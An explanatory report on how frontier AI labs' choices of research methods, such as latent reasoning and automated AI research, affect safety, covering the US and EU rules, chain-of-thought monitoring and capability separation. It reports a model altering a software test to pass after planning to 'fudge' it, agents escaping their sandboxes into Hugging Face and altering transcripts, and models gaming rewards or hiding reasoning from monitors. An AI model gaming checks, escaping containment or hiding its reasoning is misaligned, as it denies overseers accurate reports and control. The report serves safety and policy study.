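# Choosing which capabilities to research as a safety decision inside AI labs

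## What research choices are and what the rules leave to the lab

A research choice is a decision about which ability, architecture, training method or data an AI lab invests in. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make these choices long before anyone outside can test a finished product. Many have no bearing on safety, but some change how much harm a model could do or how well people can supervise it. These include pursuing automated AI research (using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers), training agents to work alone for long periods, and adopting methods that make a model's reasoning harder to read. For example, a lab can make its next model cheaper to run by having it do less of its reasoning in readable text. Customers may get the same answers for less money, but the lab's staff can see less of what the model is doing and why.

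### From architecture to release

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the procedure for combining them with the text a user supplies. Engineers fix most of the architecture before training starts, including how many layers of arithmetic the input passes through, what information each layer can use, and whether any of the result loops back for another pass. Changing these later often means training again from the start. Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

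Pretraining comes next, and it usually takes a large share of the computing budget. The model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting model is fluent and knows a great deal, but it is not yet good at completing a whole task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model further by having it try a task many times. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more frequent. On a programming task, the score might depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. Because developers do not have to write out the right steps, RL can take a model beyond the examples in its training text. But developers also do not choose the steps, so if the model finds a way to pass the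 tests without solving the problem, RL strengthens that habit too. The choice of tasks matters as much as the algorithm. Rewards for long unsupervised software projects produce independence, and rewards for successful machine learning experiments produce research skill.

The lab then tests the model, including for dangerous abilities. Its employees use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and this internal use can begin well before testing ends. Finally, the lab releases the model by giving customers access or letting the public download the weights.

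A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. One pass through the network allows only a limited amount of computation, so a model does better on hard problems if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. An overseer can read them too. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a model that altered a software test so that the existing code would pass, after writing in its chain of thought that it intended to "fudge" the test. Someone who saw only the passing test might have accepted the work. The chain is imperfect evidence, because a model can leave out considerations that shaped its answer, but it often shows intentions that don't appear in the answer.

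Every token in the chain also takes computing time. Delaney and colleagues warn that a shift away from human-language reasoning might deliver comparable performance at lower cost. They describe a coordination problem in which all developers might be better off if everyone kept models readable, yet each may abandon readability for fear that a rival will do so first. They call what a developer gives up to keep its models readable the "monitorability tax". Nobody can know its size in advance. If it is large, the case for cheaper reasoning deserves consideration, since the savings reach users and free computing power for other work, including safety testing.

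### Choosing what to research and choosing what to release

A research choice determines what a lab knows how to build, while a release choice determines who may use a finished model and on what terms. A lab can partly undo a bad release choice by restricting access or withdrawing the model, unless it has already published the weights. Withdrawing the model leaves the lab's knowledge of how to build it in place, along with the code and the later projects that depend on that knowledge.

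One way to tell a research choice from a deployment choice is to ask whether the decision would still matter if the lab never sold the model. A decision about automated AI research would, because the lab is itself the main user. So would a decision about readable reasoning, because a lab that runs agents on its own computers needs some way to monitor them. California's law instead draws its main line at deployment. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A lab can therefore build a model and use it for its own research without deploying it in the legal sense, although some of the law's duties still apply to models used only inside the lab.

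### What safety frameworks do

A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking measured dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The lab names a kind of catastrophe, such as a model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold of ability at which the danger becomes serious and tests whether its models reach it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab applies the safeguards it has promised, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can get from the model.

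Working in this order makes sense because nobody can reliably predict what a new training method will produce, and a lab that waits for a measurement does not abandon useful research on a guess. The threshold is also tied to the harm itself, whatever method produced the ability. The drawback is that the test needs a model to run on, and by then the lab has usually chosen the method and paid for much of the training. Capability thresholds also do not measure changes in how easily people can supervise a model. Suppose two models score the same on a test of weapons knowledge, but one reasons in open text and the other mostly does not. A framework based only on that score would require the same safeguards for both.

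### What the law requires as of December 2026

Labs wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before legislators took up the idea. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties, with protection for whistleblowers. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version resembles California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice or by other means, according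 to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Training used more than 10^26 computing operations | Same | Models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
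| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Signatories, with lighter reporting for smaller firms |
| Goes to the public | Safety framework; report at each release | Same | Summaries of framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
| Goes to the authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Same | Full framework and model report |
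| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The California statute lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. Two of these cover internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer decides the substance of each subject, including where to set its thresholds and which safeguards to use.

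The report due at release must cover the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments. It does not have to cover architecture or training method. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The public sees even less about internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and instead required developers to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

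New York's version, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to describe the framework "in detail" and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No large developer may develop a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not its research. Another clause may matter more in time because it lets the new state office consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. On a broad reading, these could extend to training methods without another vote in the legislature.

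*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European text, goes furthest into how a lab builds its models. It sets out a "model report" that a signatory gives to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.1 calls for a high-level description of the architecture, the training method and the data, and of how these differ from the signatory's other models. It also covers the model's use in developing other models, which touches on automated AI research. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory outlines the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. The signatory must also have a detailed description of the architecture ready in case the AI Office requests one.

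Measure 7.5 comes closest to addressing the choice between readable and more efficient reasoning. The report must contain the information the AI Office needs to see whether a model materially changes the risk landscape. Examples include novel architectures that materially improve computational efficiency, and a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". A lab that improved efficiency through a new design that moved reasoning out of text could fall under both. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but its interim report must already include the Measure 7.5 information.

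### Whether any rule codifies a research choice

None of the three texts names an ability that a lab must not pursue or a training method that it must avoid, and none requires a lab to keep a readable chain of thought. The Code gives independent evaluators access to a model's chains of thought "if available", so a lab is still free to build models that write out very little of their reasoning.

The rules do touch research choices in some ways, including through disclosure to the AI Office. Measure 1.3 of the Code can also apply before any new model exists. If a signatory is about to change materially how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that the risks of at least one model would become unacceptable, it must reassess its framework. But it only has to reassess, and it makes the first judgement about what is foreseeable. Measure 4.2 is stronger. Signatories may proceed with "the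 development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this can stop a project in the middle of training. However, the signatory writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code requires a full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market and when later changes call for a new one. Earlier in development, it requires only lighter tests at trigger points that the signatory also defines.

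The American statutes could also constrain research choices indirectly, because both require a large developer to comply with its own published framework. New York's expressly penalises failure to do so. If a lab's framework said it would not train models whose reasoning fell below some standard of readability, because its safeguards depend on reading that reasoning, the state could hold it to that promise. The lab could still amend the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither statute requires a lab to make such a promise, and a lab that expects to need flexibility has a reason not to.

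### What the bills before Congress would add

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill covers risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since proposed a revised version, and there are now two stronger proposals as well. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

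The proposals differ on how early the government steps in. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Such approval governs release, but it would also influence research indirectly, because a lab has less reason to fund a capability if it expects the regulator to reject models that have it.

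The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would come closest to regulating research. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a new method while the lab was still trying it out, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would constrain a lab's total effort, but the lab would still choose which abilities to pursue and how to train for them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The White House is moving sooner on a narrower point. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

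### Why rules lag behind methods

Legislators cannot easily write rules about techniques they have never heard of, and labs have commercial reasons to keep promising techniques secret. Outsiders often learn of a method from its effects. For example, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers began to argue in September 2026 over signs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text. The European model report gives one regulator more information, but it too can arrive as late as the product.

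The people who led the drafting of the Code saw a related weakness in the AI Office. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended a technical foresight unit. They also described how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers.

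A rule that named a particular architecture would probably become outdated faster than a compute threshold, and a lab could avoid it by using a close variant. The Code avoids these problems by describing an effect, so Measure 7.5 covers a chain of thought that people can no longer follow, whichever technique caused it. But someone has to notice the effect and report it, and while a method is still experimental, only people at the lab can do so.

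## Finding the choices that carry risk while they can still be changed

People inside a lab can catch a risky method at six points: when they set the research agenda and hire for it, design the architecture, assemble the pretraining data, design the RL tasks and rewards, commit computing power to the large training run, and start using the model themselves. At each successive point, they usually know more about the method but find it harder to abandon.

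### Six points for changing course

When a lab first funds a line of research, it has no model to test, so its managers have to judge from theory, other people's results and the reason the method is supposed to work. For example, latent reasoning is carried in a model's internal numbers instead of in readable text. The first argument for it in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* is that a model loses a lot of information when it has to pass its reasoning through text. If a method works better because it bypasses text, managers can foresee that the model will be harder to supervise by reading what it writes. If the lab stops at this point, a few researchers lose some months of work. Stopping becomes more disruptive as the lab hires specialists and their projects multiply. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety research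 organisation Redwood Research, suggests two rough measures of a company's investment in such designs: the share of research computing power they use and the number of researchers working on them.

Once engineers have drawn up an architecture, they can examine it before training anything. For example, they can calculate its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows how to do this from the design and the training plan alone. Engineers can also run a pilot on small models. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small open looped models, which run the same layers several times before writing each word, and increased the number of passes. They planted decisive information in each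 question, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and in some tests told the models to hide what had driven their answers. A second model then checked whether the chain of thought admitted relying on the information. With more passes, models told to hide the information did so more successfully on three of the eight tasks, while the other five showed no clear decline in monitorability. Looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

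Such a pilot could reasonably lead a lab to test further, but it could not show whether a large looped model would be safe. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks, where labs most need monitoring, because the small models could not handle them. Still, a pilot takes few resources, and Redwood Research notes that a company gives up less if it stops a hard-to-monitor architecture early in research and development.

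Labs can assess pretraining data by inspecting samples and training small models on different mixtures. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists data sources among the changes that researchers worry could make models harder to monitor. Before the large run, a lab can drop a source and lose only what the model would have learned from it, but engineers have no simple way to remove that source's influence from the weights afterwards. Text written by earlier models needs particular attention because it can pass their defects on to new ones. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* raises this concern about fine-tuning, a later stage in which OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones.

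RL produces evidence that no earlier stage can. OpenAI found that as RL to improve their abilities continued, its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised. If staff notice such a change in time, they can return to a saved copy of the model and lose only the computation since then. But staff sometimes notice a problem too late. OpenAI had already released some models when it discovered, with a new automated scanner, that some of the grader models used in their training had been able to read their chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

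Redwood Research reviewed this and judged it moderately strong evidence that the error had done no serious damage, but noted that the measurements could miss changes in rare behavior. If a model mentioned power-seeking goals in one attempt out of a thousand, and the grader marked it down only then, the model might learn to stop mentioning them while its overall score stayed the same. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the company's second such incident. Neither company had decided to grade the reasoning, so a lab has to check what its training runs did as well as what its staff approved.

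Before the large run, the lab can judge only from its pilots and the trend across them. The run then takes money and months of computing time, and other teams plan products around the result. Pilot results may also not hold at larger scale, since OpenAI lists the continued scaling of existing algorithms as a possible threat to monitorability. A lab can limit its losses by testing saved copies of the model during the run and agreeing in advance which results would stop it.

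Internal use gives the richest evidence because the model is doing real work, but the model can also do real harm. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its system for monitoring chains of thought was not running, and would otherwise have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. Outside investigators from METR, an evaluation organisation, could not query it afterwards, and they found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A lab can switch off a model like this within minutes, but replacing the code it wrote, or later models trained on its outputs, takes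 much longer.

### Four questions for screening a choice

A large lab runs far more experiments than it could review for safety one by one. Four questions help it pick out the ones that need attention:

- Does the choice weaken a safeguard the lab is using?
- Does it speed up AI progress generally?
- Can the lab undo it?
- Will rivals copy it?

To answer the question about safeguards, a lab needs a list of the ones it relies on and what each depends on. For many labs, that list should include monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI names this as one of several layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, cites cases in which such monitoring revealed models gaming their rewards or pretending to share their developers' aims. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*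 (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider how their development decisions affect how well the chain of thought can be monitored. A new method could also strengthen a safeguard. For example, some researchers think that rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers might lead models to write out more of their thinking.

Whether a choice speeds up AI progress overall usually depends on how widely its benefits spread. Better training on chemistry problems mostly improves chemistry. A method that makes every experiment cheaper, or an agent that can run experiments by itself, brings forward many later abilities at once and leaves less time to prepare for the dangerous ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand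 or control the systems. The same acceleration would also bring forward medicine, science and safety research, so if a choice would speed up progress, that is a reason to examine it closely but not in itself a reason to stop.

How easily a lab can undo a choice depends on the cost of retraining and on whether it has kept a working version of its model without the new method. A lab that has moved every team to the new design, or trained several successors on its outputs, may no longer have a version it can return to. Maintaining the older version takes computing power and staff, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the lab would lose if the method turned out badly.

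Rivals' likely response can count for or against going ahead. If a lab is first with a method and it works, others may adopt it, and the lab cannot make them stop. Secrecy offers limited protection. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the concern over GPT-6 Astra's architecture to a press report. But if rivals are about to adopt the method anyway, a lab that abstains gives up performance and reduces the risk only from its own models. There is already some movement toward such methods. Redwood Research calculates that the open-weight model Kimi-K3 does more serial computation per layer outside readable text than standard designs do, which it considers somewhat concerning. A lab's restraint can therefore delay a method for everyone if the lab leads the field, but has much less effect if it is following others.

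The answers also suggest what kind of review a choice needs. If a method threatens a safeguard and would be hard to undo, the lab has good reason to test the safeguard in a pilot before the large run, even when harm seems unlikely. Technical tests help less when a method's main risk is faster progress across the field, because the model may work as intended. The lab's leaders then have to decide whether the acceleration is acceptable.

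### Whether to act before or after the evidence arrives

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote a post asking how best to ban latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought. He began with the labs' own risk reports, in which they argue that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught. That argument depends heavily on the chain of thought, because models still struggle to do anything so difficult without writing out the details. Hubinger thinks latent reasoning is harmful almost entirely to the extent that it makes sabotage easier to hide. Its defenders answer that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity directly, could make up for the lost text. Hubinger argued that if this is true, the defenders should be able to demonstrate it in tests.

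Hubinger therefore proposed that labs use a model internally only if tests showed that it could not get serious sabotage past a monitor, even when testers tried to bring out its full ability to do so. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the lab uses in practice. A lab that failed the test could improve its monitoring or remove the method that caused the problem.

Better monitoring is a realistic option in some cases. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor supervised a stronger model better when it had more computing time, and that asking the stronger model follow-up questions also helped. Those questions help by producing more reasoning to read, so they may help less with a model that reasons mostly outside text. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the gate would also apply to a model that had become better at unwritten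 reasoning through scale alone, which a ban on particular architectures would miss.

One respondent preferred the gate to no commitment, but wanted labs to rule out latent-reasoning architectures as well. By the time a lab can run the test, many people have worked hard on the model and the company has strong reasons to use it. With every new model, staff would argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether the result applied to real work. The respondent expected these disputes to tend to end in approval, and expected labs to make partial fixes, such as a little extra fine-tuning, rather than repeat an expensive training run. The respondent also objected that the test covers only a few known kinds of misbehaviour, while a readable chain of thought can also reveal problems that nobody had anticipated.

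Hubinger replied that a harmful method is easier to remove once there is clear evidence against it. The respondent agreed that evidence helps but doubted it would arrive in time, because a new architecture may change the trend before it noticeably changes any single result. Suppose ordinary models and a new design both start with a score of 10 for unwritten reasoning, and each generation adds one point to the ordinary models and two to the new design. After one generation the scores are 11 and 12, a gap that chance could explain. After four they are 14 and 18, but by then the lab has built four generations around the new design.

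Recent measurements partly support both sides. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs can therefore detect a large change within a single generation, as Hubinger's gate requires. But both findings concern finished models, and OpenAI released Astra despite the decline. Neither comparison separates the effect of architecture from that of greater general ability, so a lab could not tell from these results alone which method to remove.

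A ban on an architecture can also rule out a useful method that would have passed every test, a drawback that a gate largely avoids. How much weight this drawback deserves depends on how often early tests detect a harmful method and how often a lab gives one up after the large run, and Hubinger and the respondent disagree about both.

### What a pilot is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these two rates interact. A new method has a 20% chance of being harmful. A pilot takes 1 unit of resources and catches 60% of harmful cases. When it catches one, the lab drops the method before the large run. Retraining a finished model without the method takes 100 units.

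If the lab always retrains when it finds harm, then without a pilot it expects to spend 20% of 100 units, or 20 units. With a pilot, only 8% of cases are harmful and still undetected at the large run, so it expects to spend 8 units plus 1 for the pilot, or 9 in total. If commercial pressure instead leads the lab to retrain only a quarter of the time, it ships three quarters of the harmful methods that reach the finished model.

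| | Expected cost if the lab always retrains | Expected cost if it retrains a quarter of the time | Cases in which a harmful method ships, if it retrains a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pilot | 20 units | 5 units | 15% |
| With a pilot | 9 units | 3 units | 6% |

Pressure makes the pilot look less valuable to the lab just as it becomes more important for safety. The saving falls from 11 units to 2, because a lab that rarely retrains has few retraining costs to avoid. If it retrained less than one time in twelve, the pilot would cost more than it saved. A lab that considered only its own budget would then skip the pilot, even though the pilot would still prevent more than half of the harmful releases.

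The example assumes that the lab always drops a method after a bad pilot result and loses nothing by doing so, that tests on the finished model find every remaining harmful case, and that retraining fixes the problem. It doesn't count the harm itself. It also assumes no false alarms. If the pilot wrongly flagged 10% of harmless methods, the lab would lose a harmless method in 8% of all cases. That would cancel the 11-unit saving if a harmless method were worth more than about 138 units, and the 2-unit saving if it were worth more than 25.

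The result depends most on the 60% detection rate. If the respondent is right that some architectures' effects appear only over several generations, a pilot might catch only 10% of harmful cases. The lab that always retrains would then expect to spend 19 units with the pilot and 20 without it, and a lab under pressure would still ship harmful methods in 13.5% of cases. For methods whose effects appear this late, a lab would have to decide from the design itself or find a way to ensure that it retrains more often.

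## Testing whether one capability can be advanced without another

A lab that decides an ability is too dangerous to pursue still has to find a way to improve other abilities without improving that one. This can be hard. For example, training that makes a model better at programming usually makes it better at breaking into computers, because both depend on understanding what code does. If all abilities rose together, a lab could choose only how fast to advance them, so holding back the dangerous ones while improving the rest depends on being able to separate them.

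### From whole societies to a single firm

In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on the ways humanity could end, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrived and in what order. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this differential technological development. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it.

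Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They sorted helpful technologies by how they reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes, such as low-emission energy, provide the same benefit at lower risk.

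Governments apply differential development to separate industries, so a subsidy for solar panels does not make coal plants more efficient. A frontier lab puts most of its effort into one general model, which uses the same weights for chemistry, programming and hacking. Its managers have more direct control than a government does, though, and can drop a data source or a set of RL tasks without persuading anyone outside the company. Differential development works inside a lab only if such changes affect one ability much more than the others, which experiments can test.

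### Why abilities rise together

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all kinds of text with a single set of weights. To predict the next line of a program, the model has to keep track of what the earlier lines did, a skill that also helps it find flaws an attacker could use. RL adds habits that help with almost any long task, such as checking results and trying another approach after a failure. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3.1 Pro model with RL across hundreds of areas at once, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model improved in every one.

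In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues measured how strongly different abilities correlate across language models. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models. That combination explained about three quarters of the variation. They treated it as a general capability score and checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it.

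Models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of around 0.8 with their capability, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. A lab could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a more capable model, then present ordinary progress as safety progress. More capable models also generally did better on a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

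Some results depended on the choice of measure. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy, and it was closely correlated with general capability. A measure that only compared confidence with accuracy was much less correlated with capability.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Most of their developers built them in similar ways and made little effort to limit any particular capability, so the correlations cannot show what would happen if a lab tried. Similarly, height and weight are correlated across a population, but a diet can change a person's weight without changing their height.

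Kimi K3, a later model and the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had less even abilities. It did well on general benchmarks, but it lagged in 2026 when government institutes in Britain and the United States tested it on a simulated attack against a company's network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the gap to an accusation by US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If the accusation is true, K3 would mainly have learned the abilities shown in those outputs, which may have included little hacking.

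### Safety research that improves capability

Work meant to make models safer often makes them more useful too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) argues that safety researchers should try to improve safety relative to general capabilities, including reasoning, planning, helpfulness and following clear instructions, and should measure both to show that they have done so. By this standard, a method that makes a model safer only by making it smarter achieves little, since a smarter model can also do more harm.

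The history of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, suggests that a strict version of this rule would hold back alignment research. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is RL from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This method was key to training the early AI assistants, so it also made models more helpful. His other example is monitoring the chain of thought, which became possible through advances in reasoning models.

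A lab that had refused all safety research with a capability benefit might have gone without both methods. The rule works better for comparing projects. If two projects would improve safety equally, the lab can fund the one that adds less general capability. It can also stop counting a project as safety work if the next larger model would have brought the same improvement.

### How labs already steer

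Labs already choose, within limits, which abilities to advance. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but does not prioritise this. He said OpenAI feels more urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

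This is good evidence that a lab can speed up the growth of one ability, but weaker evidence that it can stop an ability from growing, because general training may still improve a model's mathematics when nobody targets it. Pachocki did not estimate how much improvement extra focus would bring, or how much of it would spread to other kinds of reasoning.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a policy that relies on this kind of steering. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, published it as work in progress. Most plans for an international AI project would put all frontier training under the project's control, which would hold back the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones. Forethought would restrict a training run only if it exceeded a set amount of computation and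 was aimed at a dangerous ability. Those abilities would be automating AI research or chip design, and producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

Companies could still train large models for other purposes. In one version, they would need permission and have to accept oversight, such as regular tests during training or supervisors inside the company. In a looser version, they would not need permission, but producing a model with a prohibited ability would be illegal.

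Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up abilities that help people cope with rapid change. Forethought's examples include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding mutually beneficial agreements. A country might even want its rivals to have some of these abilities, because both sides gain when they are better at finding treaties they can accept. Forethought also expects companies to resist less if they can keep doing profitable frontier research.

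Forethought acknowledges that regulators might fail to cover every dangerous ability. Someone might also fine-tune an allowed model, training it further on a small set of chosen examples, until it gained a prohibited ability. One reader objected that it would be difficult to define clearly which AI can meaningfully do AI research by itself. Forethought's article compares the problem with financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can specify every form of it. But people who commit fraud usually know what they are doing, while engineers who train a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at AI research, since much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments.

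Pachocki notes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. A program can check code within seconds, and events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but nobody has a comparable way to score advice on an ethical dilemma. A lab that applies its usual methods to every ability will therefore probably make faster progress on programming, and thus on automating AI research, than on many of the abilities Forethought lists as helpful. To reverse that order, the lab would need better ways to measure the helpful abilities as well as a larger budget for them.

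### Removing dangerous material from training data

A lab can also try to prevent a model from learning the dangerous ability. This approach suits biological weapons relatively well because much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge, and a filter can look for the documents that contain it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers filtered out text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant text, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt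 or through a search tool, because filtering had not removed their general ability to apply what they read.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared filtering with stronger methods. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the closest subject they wanted to keep. They trained models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the text.

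One group of models received only this filtering. For another group, the researchers used a method from Rathi and Radford (2026) that filters individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. They pretrained a third group on filtered data and then applied unlearning, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal response to medical text and is meant to preserve its response to other text.

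Glarou and Jaggi proposed a method called suppression, which is applied during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step on some of the removed medical documents with the goal reversed, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the results for the largest models. Loss is higher when a model assigns the correct answer a lower probability, so a larger increase means the model has become worse at the subject. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, a model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

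| Method | Rise in general loss | Rise in biology loss | Rise in medical loss | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Word-level filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning did the most damage to medical ability at first, but it was almost as easy to undo as document filtering. Suppression took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. It also spared biology better, with medical loss rising about seven times as much as biology loss, compared with four times under unlearning and three times under either kind of filtering.

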